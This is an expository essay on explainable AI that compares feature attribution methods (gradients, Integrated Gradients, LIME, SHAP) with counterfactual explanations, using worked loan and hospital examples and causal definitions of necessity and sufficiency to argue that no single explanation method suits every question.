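# Whether one ideal explanation method exists for machine learning models, and the case for combining several

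## What attribution and counterfactual methods compute

Explainable artificial intelligence research tries to account for what machine learning models do. Much of it deals with single decisions, such as a lender's software rejecting a loan application, which the applicant, the lender or a regulator may want explained. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods, and two families dominate the literature. Feature attribution methods give each input feature, such as income or age, a score for its part in the output. Counterfactual methods find a changed version of the input, usually as close as possible to the original, that receives a different decision. An attribution and a counterfactual can point to different features for the same rejection, and so can two attributions. Whether any method should be the standard depends a good deal on what each one calculates.

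### Models and explainers

A trained model is a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), the features of one case, and returns a number f(x), such as an estimated probability that a borrower will default. A threshold turns that number into a decision. Training sets the function's weights, which stay fixed until someone retrains it. If the formula is short, a person can read the weights and follow the calculation, but even a small network can have too many weights for that. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) built a small network with 941 weights to predict law students' first-year grades from only three inputs.

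An explainer is a procedure that takes a trained model and usually one input, and returns an explanation of the model's output. The explainers described here are all post hoc, meaning that they work on a trained model without changing it. The alternative is to train a model simple enough to need no explainer. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) distinguishes global explanations, which describe the whole function, from local ones, which describe its behaviour around one input. The distinction matters because a feature can be very important across a population but irrelevant in a particular case, or the reverse, as *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out. Someone who wants to know why their application was refused therefore needs a local explanation. Analysts sometimes pool the local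 scores from many cases to get a global picture, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes.

Explainers also differ in the access they need. Some require the model's derivatives, while others are model-agnostic and need only to run the model on inputs and read its outputs.

### Feature attributions

The simplest attribution method is the gradient. For a single case and a differentiable model, it computes one slope per feature, which is how fast the output rises when that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-feature example where this method fails. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns x zero attribution, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the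 output from 0 to 1.

Their own method, Integrated Gradients, gets round the flat stretch with a baseline, a reference input or population against which an attribution method compares the case. The procedure moves in a straight line from the baseline b to the case x, takes the gradient at points along the way, averages it, and multiplies each feature's average slope by the distance that feature has travelled:

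score of feature i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-feature example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is their product, 1. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(b), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. They recommend a black image as the baseline for image models, but credit data has no equally natural baseline. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely contains a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally shift the attribution.

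LIME, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues, approximates the model near a single case with a linear model that a person can read, and it needs no gradients. It first represents the case as a list of components that can be on or off, such as the words of a text. It then creates many variants by switching off random components, and records the model's output for each. Each variant gets a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width set by the user, so closer variants count more. LIME then fits a linear model to the weighted outputs, allowing only a few non-zero coefficients, which serve as the explanation. If a model diagnoses a patient with flu, the explanation might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

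The width σ sets the neighbourhood, meaning the inputs near the case for which the explanation should match the model. If the function is curved, wide and narrow neighbourhoods can give different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that if the model curves sharply even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation, meaning one that closely matches what the model does.

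SHAP comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides the proceeds of a joint venture among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and divide up the gap between the model's output for this case and its average output. Begin with no features, where the best guess is the average. Add the case's feature values one at a time and credit each feature with the change it brings. When features interact, the credit depends on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order. Write v(S) for the expected output given only the features in a subset S. The score of feature i is then

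φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Three features have 8 subsets and thirty have more than a billion, so software usually estimates the Shapley sum instead of computing it exactly. One estimator, KernelSHAP, fits a weighted linear regression much like LIME's, with weights chosen so that the coefficients estimate the Shapley values.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one attribution of this additive form has three properties together. The scores plus the average output must equal f(x), a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This result holds only once v(S) is defined, which requires choosing what stands in for the features left out of S. One can average over people who share the values in S, draw the missing values from a reference population regardless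 of S, or use the values of a single reference person. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress that the two kinds of averaging give different results when features depend on one another, as income and savings surely do. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) observes that many different Shapley values exist despite the uniqueness theorem.

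Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit, 1, because x₁ is the smaller value along the straight path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley calculation averages over the two orders in which the features can change from their baseline values to their input values. In each order, the output stays at 0 until the second feature changes and then rises to 1, so each feature gets an average credit of one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring either result "somewhat subjective".

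Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that the gradient, LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and four related methods all fit a linear function to the model. The methods differ in the neighbourhood around the case where they fit the function and in how they measure the error. For the gradient, the neighbourhood shrinks to the case itself. Integrated Gradients uses scaled-down copies of the case. LIME and KernelSHAP both use copies with some features switched off, but they weight those copies differently. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they want authors to report the assumptions along with the scores.

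### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

Wachter and colleagues introduced counterfactual explanations with a loan applicant who learns that the lender said no because her income was £30,000, and that £45,000 would have been enough. Their way of finding such a statement turns training around. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights; the counterfactual search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input. It looks for the input c that minimises

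λ × (f(c) − y)² + d(x, c)

where y is the wanted output. The first term shrinks as the output approaches y, and the second grows as c moves away from the real case x. The number λ sets the rate of exchange between them. The search solves for c, raises λ, and repeats until f(c) is close enough to y. Different random starting points can end at different inputs, and Wachter and colleagues are happy to offer several of these as a varied set.

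The counterfactual depends heavily on the choice of distance d. The paper recommends dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies between people, and adding up the results. The division makes a given change count for less in a feature that varies widely, and the sum of absolute changes tends to leave most features unchanged. The paper compares this distance with unscaled squared distance on the law-school data. One student had a grade average of 3.1 and an entrance test score of 39.0, and the search looked for changes that would lower the student's slightly above-average prediction to the average. Unscaled squared distance gave a grade average of 1.5 and a test score of 38.4, while the recommended distance gave a test score of 34.0 and the same grades. For another student, the unscaled version gave a grade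 average of 8.4.

A single counterfactual shows one way to a different decision and is silent about the rest. DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, developed, therefore searches for k counterfactuals at once and minimises

average shortfall from the wanted decision + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × diversity

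The shortfall term drops to zero once a counterfactual clears the threshold by a margin, because reaching a perfect score would take larger changes than approval requires. The diversity term is the determinant of a matrix whose entry for each pair of counterfactuals is 1/(1 + distance). For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 − s², where s is the entry for the pair. This determinant is zero if they coincide and close to 1 if they are far apart. Raising λ₂ makes the counterfactuals more varied but also makes the changes larger. DiCE is still a standard baseline, for instance in *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026).

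A counterfactual and an attribution can take the same form. Fokkema and colleagues subtract the original input from the counterfactual and treat the result, one number per feature, as an attribution. The two still differ in meaning. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) link counterfactuals to whether a feature value was necessary for the decision and attributions mainly to whether it was sufficient.

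Much of the appeal of counterfactuals comes from algorithmic recourse, a person's ability to obtain a better decision from a model by changing things within their power. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, framed recourse as the optimisation problem of finding the easiest action open to a person that makes the model's decision favourable. Wachter's search isn't restricted to such actions, so it may return a different age or race. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, collected several competing definitions and proposed that recourse requires answers to two questions, why the lender refused the loan and what the applicant can do to get it in future. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) still builds its account on these two questions. A counterfactual gives the profile that would have succeeded,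 but not how to reach it.

### One refused loan, several answers

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula 0.5 × income + 0.3 × credit history + 0.2 × savings, where each feature runs from 0 to 1, and approves anyone who scores at least 0.6. One applicant scores 0.46 and is refused. In the table, she appears beside two other people who would be approved.

| | Weight | Refused applicant | Average applicant | High-income applicant |
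|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Credit history | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Savings | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score | | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The gradient consists of the three weights, so income ranks first, then credit history, then savings. A LIME-style linear fit run directly on the three features would return the same weights at any neighbourhood width, because the function's slope is the same everywhere. Every applicant therefore gets the same explanation, including those with a spotless credit history.

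For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Income gets 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.7) = −0.05 and credit history gets 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.18. Savings get 0 because she has as much as the average applicant. The scores add up to −0.23, the difference between the model's output for her, 0.46, and its output for the average applicant, 0.69. Credit history is now the main reason, with a score more than three times as large as income's. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores from the same baseline.

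The counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that adds the 0.14 points she lacks. Income alone would have to rise 0.28, to 0.88. Credit history alone would have to rise 0.47, to 0.67, and savings alone would have to reach 1.2, which is off the scale. The smallest single-feature change is therefore in income. This result also depends on the distance measure. If credit histories typically varied twice as much between people as incomes do, the recommended rescaling would halve the distance for the credit history change to about 0.23, making it smaller than the 0.28 for income. Under ordinary straight-line distance, with all features free to move, the nearest approved profile raises income to 0.784, credit history to 0.311 and savings to 0.574.

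SHAP's disagreement with the gradient and the counterfactual depends on the baseline. If SHAP compares the same person with the high-income applicant instead of the average one, using the same model, income gets 0.5 × (0.6 − 1.0) = −0.20 and credit history gets 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.4) = −0.06, so income now ranks first. Against a reference person with an income of 0.5, her income would count in her favour, at +0.05. *The Explanation Game* (2019) warns of such reversals of sign and argues that users should choose the reference openly, as part of the question they are asking. In the terms of *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), the usual scores explain why the output was f(x) rather than the average output, and someone who wants a different contrast needs a different baseline.

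Lenders face this choice in practice. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), written at the bank Wells Fargo, explains a refusal by comparing the applicant with a reference point that the model would approve. For a linear model, its formula is the one used above. The paper discusses using very high values of every feature, the median, or the approved profile nearest to the applicant as the reference point. The nearest approved profile is itself a counterfactual, so using it as the baseline combines the two families of methods. With the single-feature counterfactual (0.88, 0.2, 0.5) as the baseline, income scores −0.14 and every other feature scores zero.

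The switch also occurs outside toy formulas. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit-bureau records and examined an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of her available revolving credit. The delinquency contributed most to her shortfall when they compared her with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. They then compared her with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more like hers and who used 27 percent of their revolving credit on average, and her revolving credit use became the largest contributor.

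All of these calculations are correct, so the lender cannot decide which reason to put in the letter by checking the arithmetic. This leaves open whether one of them is the right explanation.

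## Why the two kinds of explanation answer different questions

The refused applicant might want to know why the model scored her 0.46, why it turned her down when it approved others, or what would change its decision. Long before machine learning, philosophers argued that an explanation is good only relative to a question. If that holds for models too, her SHAP scores and her counterfactual can both be right, and it makes little sense to look for a single correct reason for her refusal.

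### Explanations as answers to why-questions

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen developed a version of this idea in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, he took a why-question to have three parts: a fact to explain, a contrast class of alternatives that might have been true instead, and a relevance relation, which determines what kind of information counts as an answer. "Why is this conductor warped?" can mean why this conductor and not that one, or why it is warped now when it was straight before. If the warped shape does some job in a power station, the question may be about its function. Van Fraassen concluded that explanation is a relation between a theory, a fact and a context, and that earlier accounts had failed because they left out the context.

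Psychologists found something similar in ordinary conversation. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of the social science literature for AI researchers, reports that people explain an event relative to some other event that did not happen. They ask "Why P rather than Q?", though Q, which Miller calls the foil, often goes unspoken. Someone who asks why Elizabeth opened the door may be wondering why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window, or why Michael didn't do it. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper that draws on the survey, adds the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a plain one, because the answer needs to cover only the difference between the two cases.

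The loan example fits this scheme well. Switching SHAP's baseline from the average applicant to the high-income one changed both the foil and the main reason for the refused applicant's score. In the counterfactual search, the foil is approval.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen's account lets anything explain anything. A believer in "astral influence" could define a relevance relation under which the positions of the planets explain the time of a person's death. The usual reply is that accepted science rules such relations out. A trained model allows a firmer check, since anyone with access can run it and see whether raising the applicant's income to 0.88 produces an approval. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong, even though it depends on the question asked.

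A harder objection is that this dependence may be harmless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a single general theory of explanation can accommodate the fact that people choose what they want explained according to their interests. The theory faces a problem only if the right answer still varies after the question is fully specified. The encyclopedia's *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* add that spelling out the contrast can sometimes remove the apparent dependence on context. On this view, a lender could keep one explainer and let the user state the comparison, roughly as the hybrid method rational Shapley values does.

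Stating the comparison does not always settle the answer, however. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley calculation divided the credit for min(x₁, x₂) differently even with the same input and baseline. The question was explicitly why the output was 1 rather than 0, but it left open how to count a contribution. In van Fraassen's scheme, that choice belongs to the relevance relation.

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, list belief in a single "silver bullet" method among five fallacies that hold explainable AI back. They attribute this belief to papers that name some desirable properties and then offer a method that has them, which leads readers to conclude that it must be the right method. But SHAP and LIME come with different lists of properties. A uniqueness proof is only as compelling as its list, and later theorems show that some lists are impossible for any explainer to satisfy.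 Biecek and Samek observe that the methods measure different things, such as sensitivity or relevance, and make different assumptions about the data. They accept that one method can suit a particular context better than another.

They also divide explanations by audience. RED explanations help developers research, explore and debug models, and can be as complicated as the model requires. BLUE explanations are for customers and patients, who need something simple and care about trust, ethics and their legal position. This division differs from the one between attributions and counterfactuals, since a developer looking for a bug may want both. Distinguishing attributions from counterfactuals requires a more exact account of what it means for a feature to be responsible for an output.

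### Actual causes and the ideal explanation

In a 2021 paper, Mothilal, Mahajan, Tan and Sharma linked counterfactuals to necessity and attributions to sufficiency. They took their account from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality, which is used to find the causes of an outcome that has already occurred, whereas most causal inference estimates the effect of an event. Here the outcome is the model's output, and the candidate causes are the feature values.

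In their version, a feature value is an actual cause of the output if, for some setting of the other features, keeping the value gives this output and changing it gives another. A but-for cause has to pass a stricter test, in which changing the value changes the output while the other features stay as they are. Both definitions extend to sets of values, provided that no smaller set within them meets the same definition.

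Their example is a model with three features, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 when

0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ ≥ 0.5

The input (1, 1, 1) totals 0.6, and all three values are actual causes. For example, x₂ is one because, if x₃ were 0, changing x₂ from 1 to 0 would lower the total from 0.5 to 0.4 and change the output. Only x₁ is a but-for cause. Changing x₁ alone to 0 lowers the total to 0.2 and changes the output, while changing x₂ alone lowers it to 0.5 and leaves the output the same.

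But-for causes capture necessity. For sufficiency, the output must stay the same when the value is kept and everything else varies. Mothilal and colleagues combine the two in what they call an ideal model explanation. It is a set of feature values that meets four conditions, relative to a chosen range of contexts, meaning the inputs under consideration:

1. Existence: at least one context has both these values and this output.
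2. Necessity: in every such context, some part of the set is an actual cause of the output.
3. Sufficiency: fixing these values produces the output in every context.
4. Minimality: no smaller part of the set meets the first three conditions.

They argue that explanations this clean are rare, and point out that no single feature is sufficient even in their small model, since x₁ alone contributes only 0.4. But the definition allows sets of features. The pair x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 guarantees a total of at least 0.5 whatever x₃ is, removing x₁ always reverses the output, and neither value is sufficient alone. The pair therefore meets all four conditions, and so does x₁ = 1 with x₃ = 1. This gives the model two ideal explanations for the same output, with no basis for preferring one. Their claim is more believable for large models, where a set that guarantees the output may have to include most of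 the features.

Mothilal and colleagues therefore use partial explanations instead, which they score with two numbers, α and β. α measures necessity. Among the contexts that have both the feature value and the output, it is the share in which the value is a cause of the output. The version they connect with counterfactuals counts only but-for causes. β measures sufficiency as the share of contexts that give the output once the feature has this value. If all eight inputs to the three-feature model are equally likely, x₁ = 1 has an α of 1 and a β of 0.75, while x₂ = 1 has 0.5 for both.

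### A feature with a small weight

The second example from Mothilal and colleagues shows how far scores can diverge even with only two features. The model outputs 1 when 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ ≥ 0.5, with both features ranging from 0 to 1, and the input is (1, 1). The weight on x₁ is four and a half times the weight on x₂. But the total is 0.55, only 0.05 above the threshold, so the output reverses if x₁ alone falls below about 0.89 or x₂ alone falls below 0.5.

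They scored the two features with LIME, with SHAP under two baselines, and with their own method, which turns counterfactuals into attributions. This method generates a set of counterfactuals and scores each feature by the fraction that change it. They call it DiCE-FA when the counterfactuals come from DiCE and WachterCF-FA when they come from Wachter's search.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
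| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, training data as baseline | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| SHAP, median baseline | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| WachterCF-FA | 1.0 | 0.975 |
| DiCE-FA | 0.975 | 0.967 |

LIME and SHAP rate x₁ well above x₂, while the counterfactual counts rate the two features almost equally. Part of this gap comes from the difference between sufficiency and necessity. If both features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, fixing x₁ at 1 gives the output 50 percent of the time, and fixing x₂ at 1 gives it only 11 percent of the time. These figures measure sufficiency. To measure necessity, we can move each feature to a random value, which reverses the output 89 percent of the time for x₁ and 50 percent for x₂. So x₂ scores more than half as high as x₁ on necessity, but less than a quarter as high on sufficiency.

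It still falls short, though, and the near-tie in the counts also arises because they include unnecessary changes. Both DiCE-FA scores can be above 0.96 only if more than nine in ten counterfactuals changed both features, when changing either would have been enough. The median-baseline row is also sensitive to the exact baseline. A baseline of exactly 0.5 for x₂ lets x₁ reach the threshold on its own and take all the credit, but with a baseline slightly below 0.5, neither feature could reach it alone and SHAP would give each of them 0.5.

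### Tests on income and credit data

Mothilal and colleagues then examined models trained on three public datasets. Adult-Income comes from the 1994 US census and has 8 features for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000. LendingClub also has 8 features and covers loan repayment at a peer-to-peer lender. German-Credit has 20 features and sorts borrowers into good and bad risks. For 200 test inputs from each dataset, they ranked the features with LIME and SHAP, then used counterfactual searches to check the top three.

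To measure a feature's necessity, they let the search change only that feature, set it to look for between one and eight different counterfactuals, and recorded the share it found. To measure sufficiency, they let the search change everything except that feature and recorded how much its success rate dropped.

The top-ranked features scored low on both necessity and sufficiency. On German-Credit, none of them had a necessity above 50 percent and many were below 30 percent, while changing the features outside the top three in combination could nearly always reverse the decision. Sufficiency was close to zero on Adult-Income and German-Credit because the search could reverse almost every decision without changing the feature being tested. LendingClub was a partial exception. One of its features is a loan grade, which the lender assigns as an indicator of repayment. LIME ranked it first for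 98 percent of inputs and SHAP for 73 percent. Changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual, but with DiCE its sufficiency stayed below 20 percent.

These are strict tests of the rankings. On German-Credit, they compare one feature with seventeen. Asking for eight different counterfactuals also limits a single feature's score, since a loan grade with seven levels has only six other values. It is also unsurprising that holding one feature out of twenty constant does not guarantee the same decision. Within the top three, higher-ranked features were generally more necessary, except for LIME's second feature on Adult-Income, which was usually education. Still, the results show that a high LIME or SHAP rank does not justify telling someone that a feature determined the decision in their case, or that changing it would reverse the decision.

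DiCE-FA's scores, which come from counting changes, differed most from those of LIME and SHAP on German-Credit. In 98 percent of the test inputs, DiCE-FA's top two features were the number of existing credits at the bank and the number of people the borrower had to support. LIME ranked these 13th and 18th on average. The correlation between DiCE-FA's average scores and those of LIME and SHAP was below 0.25 however many counterfactuals the search produced, and was sometimes negative.

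Mothilal and colleagues suggest that necessity and sufficiency may account for the difference. The design of the search also matters, as well as the question it is meant to answer. If necessity and sufficiency were the only cause, the two counterfactual scores should agree with each other, but on German-Credit they agreed less with each other than WachterCF-FA did with LIME and SHAP. A likely reason is DiCE's diversity term, which spreads the changes over many features. Varying the weight on this term between 0.25 and 1 made almost no difference to DiCE-FA, but Wachter's search has no such term at all.

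### Three accounts of a hospital model

For a more realistic case, Mothilal and colleagues rebuilt a published neural network that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. It has 222 features: 13 triage variables for how ill the patient is on arrival, 9 demographic variables such as race, gender and religion, and 200 yes-or-no features for the patient's complaints. They trained it on about 252,000 records and explained its outputs for 200 patients.

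DiCE-FA ranked the triage features as the most important group, while LIME ranked the complaints highest and SHAP the demographic features. An auditor who ran only LIME could conclude that the model decides mostly on symptoms and is therefore fair. SHAP and DiCE-FA would have prompted questions about race and gender. Mothilal and colleagues note that demographic details may be legitimate signals in medicine, so the ranking alone does not show that the model is unfair. They are concerned that an auditor's first impression depends on the choice of software.

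LIME's ranking of its top features was also doubtful. Changing the third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing the first or second. In about 26 percent of the test cases, the third-ranked feature was the Emergency Severity Index, the urgency level that a triage nurse assigns.

LIME and SHAP are both attribution methods, yet their scores on this model were almost uncorrelated. The baseline probably explains much of this. Mothilal and colleagues ran SHAP against the median value of each feature, and the median patient, like the typical patient being explained, does not have most of the 200 complaints. A feature with the same value in the case and in the baseline gets a Shapley score of zero, and SHAP scored most complaints close to zero. The way they ranked tied features then affected SHAP's order, but not the other two. So the three rankings differ for at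 least two reasons, the distinction between necessity and sufficiency and the baseline used for SHAP.

### Explaining a score and explaining a decision

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) makes the strongest case against using attributions to explain decisions. It separates the model's score from the decision that a lender or an advertiser bases on it. Its counterfactual explanations differ from Wachter's. Each is a set of features, and replacing all of their values with defaults, such as the population average, changes the decision, while replacing only some of them does not.

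One of their examples has three features, A₁, A₂ and A₃, all equal to 1. The score is A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃, and the decision is yes whenever the score is at least 1. SHAP gives A₃ the largest share of the score, 10, compared with 6 each for A₁ and A₂. But A₃ adds to the score only when A₁ or A₂ is present, and either of those is enough for a yes, so A₃ has no influence on the decision.

Running SHAP on the decision instead of the score solves that problem, and A₃ drops to zero. Fernández-Loría and colleagues then show that different decision rules can have the same SHAP scores. The table gives their three rules and adds a fourth for comparison.

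| The system says yes when | SHAP scores for A₁, A₂, A₃ | Smallest removals that turn yes into no |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ or A₂ is present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A₁ and A₂ together |
| A₁ and A₂ are both present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A₁ alone; A₂ alone |
| only A₁, only A₂, or all three are present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | any one feature |
| all three are present | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | any one feature |

Each kind of explanation omits information that the other includes. Under the third rule, A₃ has a SHAP score of zero because its positive and negative effects cancel out in the average, yet removing it reverses the decision. The fourth rule has the same counterfactuals as the third but different SHAP scores.

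Their study of Lending Club has a parallel to the first two rules. They took 71,938 three-year loans at 13 percent interest, trained a logistic regression on twelve features, and simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 23 percent. SHAP ranked the loan amount as the main factor in all four refusals they examined. One of these borrowers had six counterfactual explanations and another had fifteen, and the only explanation they shared was that the loan was too large.

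For the borrower with fifteen, they allowed only the loan amount and income to vary. SHAP gave each feature 0.5, and changing either would have reversed the refusal. They then made the lender stricter by 2.5 percentage points, so the borrower would have had to change both. SHAP still gave each feature 0.5. A borrower could not have known from those scores whether to change one feature or both.

The reference values matter here just as they do for SHAP. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues compared the four borrowers with similar approved applicants instead of the overall average, the loan amounts no longer looked unusual, and low income became the only explanation for three of the four refusals.

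Their second study concerns a fictitious advertiser who targets Facebook users predicted to be over 50 from the pages they have Liked. The model had 10,822 pages as features. It mistakenly selected one 34-year-old user, and five runs of SHAP gave four different sets of top three pages for him, with only Paul McCartney's page in all of them. The counterfactual search took a tenth of a second and found several pages, including McCartney's, and removing any one of them would have stopped the advertiser from targeting him. SHAP's results varied because it had the computing time to sample only some of a huge number of combinations, and the top three became stable with eight times as many samples. The variation is therefore little evidence about whether Shapley values are the right thing to compute.

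In the third study, a charity mails the households with the highest expected donation, which it calculates by multiplying the outputs of two models. One predicts whether a household will give and the other predicts how much. For one household, the two models shared only one of their top five features by SHAP value. The average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP value in the model that predicts the amount, but it appeared in all six counterfactual explanations of the decision to send a letter. The charity could not have learned what drove the mailing from SHAP scores for each model separately.

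The test in all three studies is whether an explanation shows what would reverse a decision, so a method designed to find reversals was likely to do best. A developer checking how a credit model arrives at its probabilities has good reason to look at the score. Fernández-Loría and colleagues themselves doubt that any one explanation will be best for every objective.

### Whether SHAP measures sufficiency

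The or-rule and the and-rule also cast doubt on the division of labour that Mothilal and colleagues propose. Under the or-rule, either A₁ or A₂ is enough for a yes, so each is sufficient but not necessary. The and-rule requires both, which makes each necessary but not sufficient. A measure of sufficiency should separate these two cases, but SHAP gives each feature 0.5 in both.

The Shapley formula shows why. With two features it reduces to

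score of feature 1 = ½ × [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(1 and 2) − v(2)]

The first bracket measures how much the output changes when feature 1 alone is added to the baseline, which tests sufficiency. The second measures how much the output changes when feature 1 is removed from the actual case, which tests necessity. SHAP averages the two. The brackets are 1 and 0 for the or-rule and 0 and 1 for the and-rule, so the average is 1/2 for both rules.

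The same calculation works for the model with weights 0.45 and 0.1. With evenly spread training data as the baseline, the brackets for x₁ are 0.47 and 0.89, which average 0.68. For x₂ they are 0.08 and 0.50, which average 0.29. Mothilal and colleagues got 0.69 and 0.28 from the SHAP software. With more features, each of the two pure tests gets a weight of one over the number of features, so together they make up a tenth of the score on German-Credit. The rest comes from inputs that mix the person's own values with baseline ones.

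LIME can lean towards necessity or sufficiency, depending on the width of its neighbourhood. A very narrow neighbourhood relies on copies of the case with a single component switched off, which amounts to a but-for test. A wide one also includes copies with many components off. Mothilal and colleagues note that the Shapley value has an extra term for comparison with the baseline, but they still class it under sufficiency. It would be more accurate to say that SHAP blends necessity and sufficiency into one number, from which a reader can recover neither, while a counterfactual shows necessity along with a specific change.

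### Whether a richer method would settle the matter

If the trouble with SHAP is that it merges two quantities, a better method could report them separately. The ideal model explanation is stricter because it must provide both at once, and such an explanation happens to exist for the refused loan applicant. Her income of 0.6 and credit history of 0.2 guarantee a refusal, because even perfect savings would raise her score only to 0.56, short of the 0.6 she needs. No single feature or other pair guarantees it. Raising her credit history far enough would always reverse the refusal, so the pair also meets the necessity condition.

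Her refusal therefore has exactly one ideal explanation, but it does not answer most of her questions. She would still need a counterfactual to learn that an income of 0.88 would be enough, and an attribution to learn that her credit history is much further below average than her income is.

The definition is also in dispute. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, argue that the 2021 version by Mothilal and colleagues changes Halpern's original conditions in ways that matter. Suppose three people can vote for a candidate who needs only one vote. Under Halpern's definition, each person's vote is an explanation of the win by itself. Under the 2021 version, as Chockler and Halpern read it, only the three votes together qualify, because when all three people vote for the candidate, no single vote is an actual cause. They see the same problem when a model labels a picture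 as a cat. The ears and nose may be enough for the label, and so may the tail and hind paws. They consider both acceptable explanations, but only the combination would qualify under the 2021 version.

Another advantage of Halpern's definition, according to Chockler and Halpern, is that the user can choose the contexts. They give the example of a brain scan that a model labels "no tumour". Tumours are so rare that almost any pixel could pass as an explanation, with high values of both α and β. To get a sensible answer, they calculate the probabilities over patients whose doctors already suspect a tumour, and require α and β to be very close to 1. Alternatively, they restrict the contexts to the most suspicious regions of the brain. The same definition can therefore give different explanations, depending on the chosen population and thresholds.

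*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) builds such choices into a family of definitions, which vary in whether they require sufficiency or necessity, in whether they consider one context or several, and in the model's confidence. In one example, a small set of pixels from a picture of a ladybug, with the rest masked, was enough for the model to label it "ladybug". Adding 20 more pixels from the same picture changed the label to "adolescent newt". The model labeled the whole picture "ladybug". The first set of pixels was sufficient against a masked background but not against a slightly fuller one, so a user asking whether those pixels explain the label has to specify the background.

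## Proofs that no explainer has every desirable property

Four results published between 2022 and 2026 limit how well a single explainer can give good answers for every question and background a user might choose. Most of the proofs are only a few lines long, so the results depend heavily on their assumptions. Bilodeau et al. and Fokkema et al. have proved further limits on using feature scores to advise people on what to change.

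### Linear approximations

When Han and colleagues showed that eight attribution methods all fit a linear function to the model, they relied on a general definition. It needs a class G of functions simple enough for a person to read, a random perturbation ξ of the case x₀, which sets the neighbourhood, and a loss ℓ, which measures the mismatch between the model f and a simple function g. The explanation is

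g* = the member of G with the smallest average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) over ξ

The average loss must be zero exactly when f and g agree on every perturbed input. LIME and KernelSHAP use the squared difference between the two outputs. Gradient-based methods use the squared difference between the slopes, which is still zero if f and g differ by a constant. If the perturbation adds Gaussian noise to the input, the best-fitting slope is the average of the model's slopes at the noisy copies, because a mean minimises squared differences. SmoothGrad computes this average, which approaches the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to zero.

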